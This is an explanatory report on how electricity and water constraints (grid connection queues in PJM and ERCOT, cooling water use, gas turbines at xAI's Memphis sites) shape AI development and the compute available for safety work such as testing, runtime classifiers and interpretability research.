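# How energy and water limits could shape AI development and AI safety practices

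## How limits on electricity and water reach AI developers

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in large buildings called data centers. The chips turn electricity into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water. Many of the power plants that supply them also evaporate water. A shortage of electricity or water can therefore limit a developer's compute, the computing capacity it uses to train and run models. Safety work such as testing a model, screening its traffic and studying its internals also takes chips and power that could otherwise serve customers. A shortage might influence how developers design models, how they run them or where they build, and it might also reduce safety work before anything else.

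Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). The difference between power and energy matters because a grid has to meet demand in its worst hour. Data centers request grid connections in megawatts, and the utility has to be able to deliver that much power on the hottest afternoon of the year. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the grid would recover 76 GW of spare capacity if US data centers cut their yearly energy use by just 0.25%, all of it at peak times.

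### From the power plant to the answer

Electricity leaves the power plant at high voltage, crosses the transmission grid and enters the data center through a substation. Inside, it passes through transformers and backup equipment to racks of servers, the computers that hold the chips. The servers use it for training, the computation that produces a model by adjusting it against large amounts of data, and for inference, the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent training run for a frontier model (one at or near the highest current capability) took about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and that a single chatbot reply takes about 10<sup>14</sup>. On those figures, one training run takes as much computation as a trillion replies. Developers also run experiments and train models they never release, which together take many times as much compute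 as the final training run.

A chatbot reply uses little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical text query. Agents use much more because they break a task into many steps and call the model at each one. The Our World in Data article *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* gives an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of around 50 watt-hours for an agent's request with reasoning.

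The split of AI power between training and inference is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training took about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% by 2030. It also assumes that inference servers will average only 20% of their full computing rate in 2030, compared with 80% for training servers, because companies need enough inference capacity for the busiest hours. These utilization figures come from conversations with industry experts, with almost no measurements to support them. If they are roughly right, a fleet can be short of compute at its daily peak and have plenty at night.

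Only about 40% of a site's peak power reaches the chips, based on Epoch AI's calculation from specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every watt the chips draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts. Network switches and other equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, bringing the total to 2.44 watts.

The last of those factors is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's standard measure of efficiency. It is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a perfect score is 1.0. Epoch AI's 1.4 describes a site at full load, when cooling demand is highest. For 2024, Smith and colleagues model an annual average of 1.145 for US facilities that serve AI equipment and 1.45 for all US data centers. Using 1.145 instead of 1.4 raises the chips' share to about half. Even a nearly perfect PUE would leave that share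 below 60%, because PUE counts all energy used inside the server as useful.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025 if they had all run at full power at once, which is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The estimate multiplies the rated power of all AI chips sold by 2.5 to account for overhead. Actual consumption is lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Worldwide, data centers' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

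Epoch AI finds that the computation a leading AI chip performs per unit of energy has grown by 40% a year (26% for a broader set of chips), but the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Even at fourfold growth, that 40% gain would leave power needs nearly tripling each year. Developers have also let training runs last longer, which spreads the energy use over more time, and the power of the largest runs has grown about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that the power of OpenAI's whole fleet rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled again in 2025, while the fleet's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

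As a rough estimate, a developer whose power was capped at its current level could still increase its compute by perhaps 40% a year by replacing old chips with new ones, if it could get them and pay for them. A rival without the cap would quadruple its compute each year.

### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In the newest AI data centers, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat away. A heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop, often of chilled water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, traces the heat through each of these loops. Water is usually consumed at the outdoor stage. A cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air, and the part that evaporates takes heat with it. Operators also have to drain some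 of the remaining water regularly because minerals build up in it. A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes and evaporates no water, but it has historically meant higher electricity bills. That extra cost may shrink because some new AI racks accept coolant as warm as 45°C, and at that temperature a dry cooler can work without a chiller even when the outside air is 40°C.

This is also why readers can infer very little about a data center's water use from the phrase "closed loop" in a company's announcement. The loop that cools the chips can be sealed while a cooling tower outside evaporates water all summer. The sealed loops themselves need almost no water. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 MW of computers takes 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

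The measure for water is water usage effectiveness (WUE): the liters a site uses for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) that its computers use. It covers on-site water only. The water that power plants use has to be added separately, which gives Masanet's formula for the total:

$$W = IT \times WUE + IT \times PUE \times EWIF$$

Here *IT* is the energy the computers use, and *EWIF*, the energy water intensity factor, is the water used per kilowatt-hour on the grid that supplies them. Each term can count either withdrawal or consumption. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) distinguishes withdrawal, which is water that users take and mostly return to the local supply, from consumption, which is water they take and lose, mainly to evaporation. The figures below are for consumption.

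Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) maps 472 of the largest sites and estimates about 74 billion liters on site and 226 billion at power plants. The on-site estimates are close, but the first report's power-plant estimate is much higher. Its higher figure for electricity use (176 TWh, against 116 TWh in the second) explains only part of the gap.

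Much of the difficulty comes from hydropower. Water evaporates from reservoirs, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity when the same dam may also irrigate farms and control floods. They also have to decide whether to subtract the water that would have evaporated without the dam. Analysts can therefore reach different figures even if they agree about what data centers do. In one US data set that Masanet cites, those two choices change the result from 84 liters per kilowatt-hour to 4.32. Guidi and Dominici used 8 liters per kilowatt-hour. When they set it to zero, their figure for water use at power plants fell by 43%, to about 128 billion liters.

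Forecasts add their own guesses about growth and cooling. Masanet ran two cases for 2030 through the formula. For WUE, PUE and EWIF he took the highest and lowest values he found in US studies, and for electricity he used a high and a low scenario from one forecaster, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The computers used 612 TWh in one case and 295 in the other, a factor of about two. Each kilowatt-hour cost 15.8 liters or 1.4, a factor of about eleven. Together they make a 24-fold spread, and it could be wider still, because the highest and lowest published electricity forecasts differ about fivefold. Better reporting would help with the on-site part, but Koomey, in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no WUE at all. (Amazon Web Services, one of the operators with the lowest figures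 in that comparison, paid for the work.)

For a developer, peak water use may matter more than the yearly total, because water systems, like grids, have to meet demand on the day it is highest. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), even Loudoun Water, which serves more than 300,000 residents and many tens of data centers in Northern Virginia, might be unable to supply all the data centers if they all used evaporative cooling in summer. Three recent upgrades to water systems for large technology companies cost nearly $1 billion in total.

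### A 100 MW site

A site whose computers draw 100 MW around the clock, not counting cooling, could run roughly 93,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 47,000 of its newer Blackwell chips. These estimates are based on two projects in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). xAI ran 100,000 H100s on about 150 MW in Memphis, and OpenAI planned to run 400,000 Blackwells on 1.2 GW in Abilene, Texas. That is 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and 3 per Blackwell, including cooling. Dividing by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 removes the cooling and gives the power each chip draws from the 100 MW.

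In *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, Alston, Love and Haider (2026) simulated a year of electricity and water use at a hypothetical Michigan site with 200 MW of computers. The table shows half of each of their figures. The first design cools its chiller, a large refrigeration machine, with a tower that evaporates water, and the second cools its chiller with air.

| Per year, for 100 MW of computers | Water-cooled chiller | Air-cooled chiller |
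|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the whole site | 1.54 TWh | 2.03 TWh |
| Water consumed on site | 3.2 billion liters | 0.1 billion liters |
| Water consumed at power plants | 2.2 billion liters | 3.0 billion liters |
| Total water | 5.5 billion liters | 3.1 billion liters |

Air cooling nearly eliminates on-site water use and cuts the total by 44%, but it takes a third more electricity and moves some of the water use to rivers near the power plants. Both designs are pessimistic because Alston and colleagues chose the worst values in the published range for midsize data centers, which imply a PUE of about 2.3 with air cooling and 1.8 without it. At the PUE of 1.145 that Smith and colleagues model for AI facilities, the same computers would need about 1.0 TWh. Estimates of power-plant water use also depend on the assumptions. The Michigan model assigns no water use to hydropower and gives about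 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, while LBNL's national average is 4.52.

If the developer instead has a fixed grid connection of 100 MW for the whole site, the water-cooled design leaves about 57 MW for computers and the air-cooled one about 43 MW. Choosing air cooling to save water would therefore reduce its compute by about a quarter. The loss would be much smaller with an efficient modern design, but saving water would still reduce compute wherever the waterless option has the higher PUE.

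### Price, delay and prohibition

A limit on electricity or water can raise the price a developer pays, delay its project, or block the project. These have quite different effects.

Limits on electricity and water affect AI developers least through price. Energy costs are small next to hardware costs, and Ostrovsky reasons that an operator who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Higher electricity prices might move a site to another state, but they are unlikely to stop it from being built.

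Delay does more harm because chips age. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server has a working life of five years, so a company that buys servers and then waits a year for power loses a fifth of their useful life, while the chips on sale get better. The delay is usually a wait for a grid connection, as in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states. Ostrovsky describes connection points as the bottleneck that has driven AI companies to generate power on site, typically with gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way. So a developer can often avoid a delay by paying for its own turbines.

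Prohibitions, such as a refused permit, a cap on turbines, or a utility with no water to sell, are limits that a developer cannot overcome by paying more or waiting. They are also the most local kind of limit. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water". A fight over water can block one site, as with the Project Blue proposal in Tucson, while leaving the next county open, so the developer's natural response is to move.

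A developer cannot escape a chip shortage by building somewhere else, because a handful of manufacturers supply the whole world. The same is true of the fast memory that sits beside each chip. A shortage of money also affects a company wherever it builds, but it limits chips, buildings and power all at once. The shortages favor different design choices. Scarce power favors getting the most computation per watt and retiring old chips early. Scarce chips favor getting more out of each one, even if that uses more electricity. Scarce memory favors smaller models, and scarce money favors whatever is cheapest overall.

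The binding limit is the input whose shortage determines how much a developer can build or run, so more of any other input would not help. Idle equipment is usually the best clue to which input is short. Chips in storage with nowhere to plug them in suggest a shortage of power, while empty racks in a finished hall that has power suggest a shortage of chips. Informed people disagree about which limit binds the industry now, and the answer may differ from company to company. Market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the AI chip market is constrained by the supply of die, the pieces of silicon inside the chips. Ostrovsky points to grid connections. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 essay that calls power less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes two findings about money from mid-2026 that point in different directions. One is that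 financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute, judging by Anthropic's expansion. The other is that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

### What a shortage does to safety work

Safety overhead is the compute, energy or time that a developer uses to make or keep a model safe, beyond what the model's basic operation requires. There are three kinds, and a shortage of electricity or water affects each in a different way.

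Runtime safeguards are checks that run while the model is in use, such as a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. They use more compute as traffic grows, so they need the most in the hours when the model is busiest. Before release, evaluators test each new model for dangerous abilities or bad behavior. This testing takes compute, but often it mostly takes time, and it happens when the company is most eager to launch. Safety research, which includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behavior), has no deadline or customer and competes for chips with every other experiment in the company.

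Economics has a simple rule for dividing a fixed supply. Give energy to each use until the last unit is worth the same everywhere. If one more megawatt-hour is worth $300 in inference and $200 in experiments, the company gains by moving it, and it should keep moving energy until the two values meet. In symbols, with a total *E* divided among *n* uses, and *V* the value of each use to the developer:

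$$V_1'(E_1) = V_2'(E_2) = \dots = V_n'(E_n), \qquad E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n = E$$

The prime marks the value of one more unit. The rule assumes that each use has diminishing returns, which seems reasonable for most uses.

The cost of an overhead follows directly. Suppose an answer takes one unit of energy and its safeguards add a fraction *o*. With energy *E* the developer can produce *E*/(1 + *o*) answers where it could have produced *E*. The share of output lost is:

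$$1 - \frac{1}{1+o} = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Under a fixed power supply, an overhead of 5% cuts output by 4.8%, one of 25% cuts it by a fifth, and one of 100% cuts it by half. At the 100 MW site, the 5% overhead occupies the equivalent of about 2,200 of the 47,000 Blackwell chips. When power is plentiful, the developer can buy 5% more energy and still serve everyone. When supply is fixed, the overhead displaces customers, which is the reason to suspect that energy limits threaten safety work. The size of *o* therefore matters a great deal, and it can fall. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, for example, came to need far less compute over time.

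The formula overstates the cost of work that can wait. If inference servers are mostly idle outside peak hours, testing and research can run then and displace few customers, though they would still compete with training and experiments for the servers. Runtime safeguards can't be delayed this way because they have to run when a request arrives.

The allocation rule also doesn't imply that safety work is cut first. When the supply shrinks, the developer cuts every use until the last unit of each is again worth the same. The largest cuts fall on uses where a large cut barely raises the value of the next unit. The developer would hardly cut a safeguard that the product could not be sold without, but might cut open-ended research a great deal. Averting a disaster mostly benefits people outside the company, so a developer that weighs only its own revenue will put a low value on the last unit of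 safety work even when energy is abundant.

The rule also leaves out several influences on real decisions. A law can require a test or safeguard no matter how much the energy would be worth elsewhere. A company may keep an expensive check because one public failure would drive away customers and staff, a loss that nobody can price per megawatt-hour. Some developers have committed to safety work, in published policies or because their leaders believe in it, and may continue it even when the rule favors cutting it.

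## Waiting for power on the Texas and mid-Atlantic grids

Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Getting electricity to them can take much longer. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait is up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

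Northern Virginia is on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity. CSIS expects Virginia and Texas to host about a third of US data center capacity in 2030. The two grids have different rules, which affect how long a developer waits for power and who loses it in a shortage.

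### How a data center gets connected

The developer starts with the local utility. It asks for a number of megawatts at a particular site by a particular date. In PJM the utility usually takes the next step, because the data center will be its retail customer. The utility either notifies PJM that it has new demand to serve or requests new transmission service. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes both routes. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates interstate transmission.)

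Engineers then add the new demand to a computer model of the grid at its peak and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They price the necessary upgrades and send the developer an estimate. If the developer accepts, engineers design the physical connection in a second study and send a second estimate. If the developer accepts again, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes this sequence, which is roughly the same on every major US grid. Power plants also go through it, in a separate queue.

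The queues have grown partly because grid operators have charged next to nothing to join them and have mostly handled requests in order of arrival. Developers therefore apply before they have a customer, and some apply for the same project in several places. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have triggered are removed from the model, and engineers may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it. One wind farm was already operating when a restudy raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. Operators have responded by requiring higher deposits and proof that the applicant has land, and by studying projects in batches, but the backlog has kept growing.

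It's hard to know how much of the data center queue is real. In October 2025 data centers were asking ERCOT for 143.5 GW, though the highest demand ERCOT had ever recorded from all its customers was 85.9 GW. AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM, tightened its requirements for data center applicants in 2025, and its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

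The utilities were also unprepared. US electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2023. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, said the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

### Which part is short

A site that gets through its studies may still have to wait for equipment, a new power line or a new power plant. Transformers, which change the voltage at every substation, are among the scarcest items. The business news site Quartz cites an estimate that US supply of large power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. The table gives typical times for each part.

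| What a site may be waiting for | How long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement for a new power plant | 34 months (median, agreements signed in 2023) | Works in Progress |
| A new power plant, from request to operation | 5 years (US median, 2025) | Osmonbekov |
| The same in PJM | More than 8 years (average, 2025) | Quartz |
| A large power transformer | 128 weeks (average, mid-2025) | Quartz |
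| A gas plant, if the owner ordered the turbine in 2025 | Until 2030 or later | CSIS |
| A high-voltage transmission line | 10 years or more | Quartz |

These waits overlap, so the longest one that applies to a site determines when it gets power. A site on a strong line near a substation with spare capacity may avoid most of them. For a site that needs a new long-distance line, the longest wait is almost always for that line. US companies completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line in 2013. Quartz gives two figures for 2024, 322 miles and 888 miles, and either would be a steep drop.

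In PJM the clearest shortage is in generation. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In the auction for 2028/29 it bought 138,318 MW, 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new plants and upgrades. These figures come from *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed 2026), an investment newsletter that cites PJM's announcement. The auction cleared at its price cap, so a higher price might have attracted more supply. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW.

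CSIS explains how the US could run short of power even though its total capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010. Grid operators plan around what each plant is likely to deliver in the hours when the grid is most strained. PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity and 78% of a gas plant's, but only 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Because wind and solar have replaced a lot of coal, the capacity available at peak demand has stayed flat since 2010 and may have fallen. This caused little harm while demand was also flat.

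Texas has added supply faster than the mid-Atlantic grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lets a new power plant connect before the grid upgrades are finished, provided the plant cuts its output when the lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy, called "connect and manage", with much of ERCOT's speed. Battery capacity on the Texas grid grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025. Even so, ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

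Forecasts of this kind deserve some suspicion because utilities build them partly from their queues. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of new supply to fill the gap, with an initial target of 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). This low-end estimate suggests that much of the shortfall came from customers who may never arrive.

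### Who loses power first

Under Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, utilities must be able to cut the demand of large new users when supply runs short and the grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced outages. The law covers users of 75 MW or more, and this requirement applies to those that connect after the end of 2025. ERCOT can also require large users that have backup generators to run them or reduce demand, after giving notice. A separate program pays large users that volunteer to cut back before an emergency. To discourage speculative requests, the law requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas. The state's Public Utility Commission sets the detailed rules.

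Texas can do this largely on its own because ERCOT's grid is within the state and FERC has little authority over it. PJM, which spans 13 states, tried to set a similar priority in 2026 and failed.

PJM has no general power to turn large users away. Its independent market monitor wanted PJM to have that power, but FERC denied the monitor's complaint in March, RTO Insider reported. PJM therefore proposed to connect all large users and decide who would cut back. PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) describes the plan as of July, in which large users that didn't bring enough of their own supply might have to reduce demand before PJM cut anyone else's. The version PJM filed in August covered new users of 50 MW or more, starting in June 2027.

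FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The legal problem was that PJM runs a wholesale system, while most data centers buy their power at retail, which states regulate. FERC kept only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large users. The ruling leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). As of early December 2026, no PJM-wide rule requires cutting power to data centers before other customers.

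There is no uniform national rule for connecting large users either. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed FERC to consider standard procedures. FERC instead issued six separate orders in June 2026, one for each regional grid operator it regulates, according to the law firm White & Case. Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that this stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

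The operators filed their proposals on November 16. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new power plants and large new users together in a single one-year review. That would be much shorter than the present waits if PJM could keep to it, but a faster study wouldn't speed up the manufacture of transformers or the construction of power plants.

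The June orders also push operators to offer a service for flexible loads, which are users that agree to reduce their demand when power is short. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already offers one. In its order, FERC describes it as an "as-available" service that lets a large user connect before the upgrades are finished and draw power for up to seven years, though SPP can interrupt the supply. PJM has to offer comparable options to data centers that share a connection with a power plant.

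### How much room flexible users could find

Interruptible service is useful because the grid rarely runs at full capacity. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity was unused half of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates how much new demand could use such spare capacity across the country.

They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together cover about 95% of US peak demand. To every hour they added the same amount of new load. Whenever the total exceeded the highest seasonal demand that the region had already served, they assumed that the new users would cut back by the excess. In simplified form, the share of energy that the new users give up in a year is:

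$$r(L) = \frac{\sum_{t} \max(0,\; d_t + L - P)}{8760 \times L}$$

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* is existing demand in hour *t*, *P* is the peak demand the grid already serves, *L* is the new load, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A larger *L* pushes total demand above *P* more often, so *r* rises with *L*. Norris and colleagues set *r* and solved for *L*. With *r* at 0.25%, the regions could together take 76 GW of new load, the same figure Ostrovsky gives. This rises to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%.

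Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals switching off completely for 22 hours. The cuts in the Duke calculation were usually partial, so they were spread over about 85 hours a year. They lasted a little under two hours on average.

CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presents the study as an argument that the existing system can already support massive additions of data centers. That holds only if the new users cut back at every peak. The study also treats each region as if power could flow freely inside it, so its estimate doesn't apply to a site behind a congested line. It assumes that power plants can run harder in spring and autumn, when their owners usually do maintenance. It leaves out plant retirements and growth in other demand, both of which would reduce the spare capacity.

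The regional results are less encouraging than the national one. At 0.5% curtailment, Norris and colleagues found room for 18 GW in PJM and 10 GW in ERCOT. PJM forecasts 30 GW of growth from data centers by 2030. Flexibility might therefore accommodate more than half of that growth, and much sooner than new power plants could, but PJM would still need the plants. CSIS's statement that the country has effectively no spare capacity is broadly consistent with the Duke result, because CSIS counts the capacity left at peak demand, while Norris and colleagues count what is left the rest of the time.

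This trade looks very good for a developer. Losing 0.25% of a server's computing over five years amounts to less than five days, while connecting a year earlier gains 365 days. But 0.25% is an average. A bad winter could bring far more interruptions, and under as-available service the data center bears that risk.

### Which AI work can pause

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a small field test in Phoenix in May 2025, which showed that an AI cluster can cut its power use on request. The startup Emerald AI ran the test with the local utility on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center. The team sorted jobs by how much slowdown their users could tolerate, from none to about half. When the grid was near its peak, the software slowed or paused the jobs that could tolerate it and left the rest alone. It cut the cluster's power use by 25%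 for three hours while keeping every job's slowdown within its limit.

The cluster drew well under a megawatt, and a 25% cut is modest. A utility in an emergency may want a site hundreds of times larger to drop most of its demand. Still, the test addressed what people had most reason to doubt, which was whether software could reduce the power AI jobs use without ruining them.

Training can pause because developers regularly save the state of a run and can restart from the last save. But the chips in a large run work in step, so slowing a few holds up all the others, and it makes more sense to slow or stop the whole run. Experiments and large batches of offline requests are easier to interrupt because each job is separate.

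Live inference can't be delayed, but a company with spare servers in another region can send requests there while the first site cuts its power use. Epoch AI describes inference as naturally suited to being spread out. The runtime safeguards that screen those requests have to move with them. Pre-release testing and interpretability research are more like experiments than live inference, so they are likely to be among the jobs that pause. At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, they would lose about a day a year, which matters little unless the day falls just before a launch.

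AI sites also have to control sudden changes in their own demand. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power demand of servers in an AI data center repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. At a site with 100 MW of servers, that is a change of more than 50 MW. SPP tells large users to change their demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. Batteries can absorb the swings and could also power part of the site through a short peak.

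All this favors deployments that can be flexible about when they draw power. A training campus with batteries can offer the utility a lot of flexibility, as can one of several inference sites that back each other up, but a single site that serves live traffic can offer much less. In an opinion piece, *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, electrical engineer Savalia (2026) predicts that customers who arrive ready to adjust their power use will get power faster.

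Developers also have more choice about where to train models. CSIS found that developers kept expanding in Northern Virginia despite the wait because they wanted its fiber networks and fast response times. Sites that only train models don't need those, and developers have been putting them in states with quicker grid connections, such as Louisiana and Mississippi. Some developers split training between sites, and many others avoid the queue for a while by installing gas turbines.

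### Does power limit American AI?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its main evidence is that developers care more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs or where the land is. It also says that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own, which would make chips a secondary concern. (China is in the opposite position, with plenty of power and too few advanced chips.)

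Epoch AI's December 2025 essay on power disagrees, and so does Ostrovsky, arguing that companies able to buy the chips can also pay extra for power.

Both sides cite xAI's gas-powered data center in Memphis as evidence, and both readings fit the facts. CSIS takes the high cost of its electricity as proof of how scarce grid power had become. Ostrovsky argues that the speed of the project shows a determined company can get around the scarcity.

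Works in Progress puts the cost of OpenAI's 1.2 GW project in Abilene at well over $40 billion. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 10.5 TWh of electricity, which would cost $1.7 billion at the average household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large users normally pay less. If the company had already bought everything, a year's delay would waste about $8 billion, enough to buy almost five years of electricity at the household price. This overstates the loss somewhat, since buildings outlast chips and a company that expects a delay can order its chips later. But it explains why developers will pay far more for power that comes sooner.

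Some power isn't available sooner at any price. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 MW from upgrades to existing nuclear plants. Constellation, which owns the plants, will invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades. Gayed puts the investment at about $4.8 million per megawatt, roughly a seventh of Abilene's cost. Google can clearly afford the power, but it may have to wait until 2028 for the first upgrade.

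The figures for data center delays in 2026 are mostly predictions. Early in the year, Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, and 5 GW was being built. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expected 50 to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late. None of these figures separates delays caused by waits for power from other delays. Axios also mentions equipment shortages and local opposition, and a project that hasn't broken ground may lack money or a customer.

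Construction meanwhile continued at a record pace. Nearly 6 GW came online worldwide in 2025, and Sightline expected more in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the size of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3-fold growth a year, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth in the power used by the largest training runs. If a lack of power were badly holding back frontier developers, the largest sites should have grown more slowly than the training runs. Individual sites progressed less smoothly. In April 2026 Abilene had 0.3 GW of its planned 1.2 GW in operation.

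CSIS's claim about unused chips would be the strongest evidence that power is the main limit, if it still held. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in. But by 2026, the analysts whom Smith and colleagues consulted were naming chips as the limit, so the main constraint may have shifted, or it may differ between companies.

Sightline's report points toward the second explanation. It found that developers who had secured power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online quickly. Epoch AI's account fits those companies better, since getting power added expense and some delay but didn't stop them from growing. A company that started looking for a large grid connection in Northern Virginia in 2026 was in the situation CSIS describes.

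## Memphis, New York and the effect of local rules

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own power if regulators allow it. Around Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed dozens of gas turbines after a state agency told the company that the turbines needed no permit. In July 2026, by contrast, New York stopped issuing state environmental permits for large data centers. Such decisions clearly affect where AI companies can build quickly, but it's harder to tell whether they affect how much the companies build in total.

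### xAI builds ahead of the grid

xAI's first large site, Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis, is the data center that came online in 122 days in 2024. The company ran turbines there before it had an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in spring 2025, and that July the county health department permitted 15. Opponents appealed against the permit and lost in December 2025, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous online guide to the documents. Anthropic has since leased the site.

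xAI put the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis and its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from the first set of turbines. An xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan on July 25, 2025. Four days later, the regulator replied that the turbines would need no permit because they were "mobile," since each sat on a trailer, and temporary, since each would run for less than 12 months. The first three were on site by August 1. These dates come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed against xAI in April. The later turbine counts come from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) and a July statement by xAI.

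| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | NAACP |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | NAACP |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | NAACP |
| June 2026 | 57 | Route Fifty |
| July 2026 | 69 | xAI |

The first 27 turbines could generate 495 MW. At 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 165,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if every turbine ran at full output.

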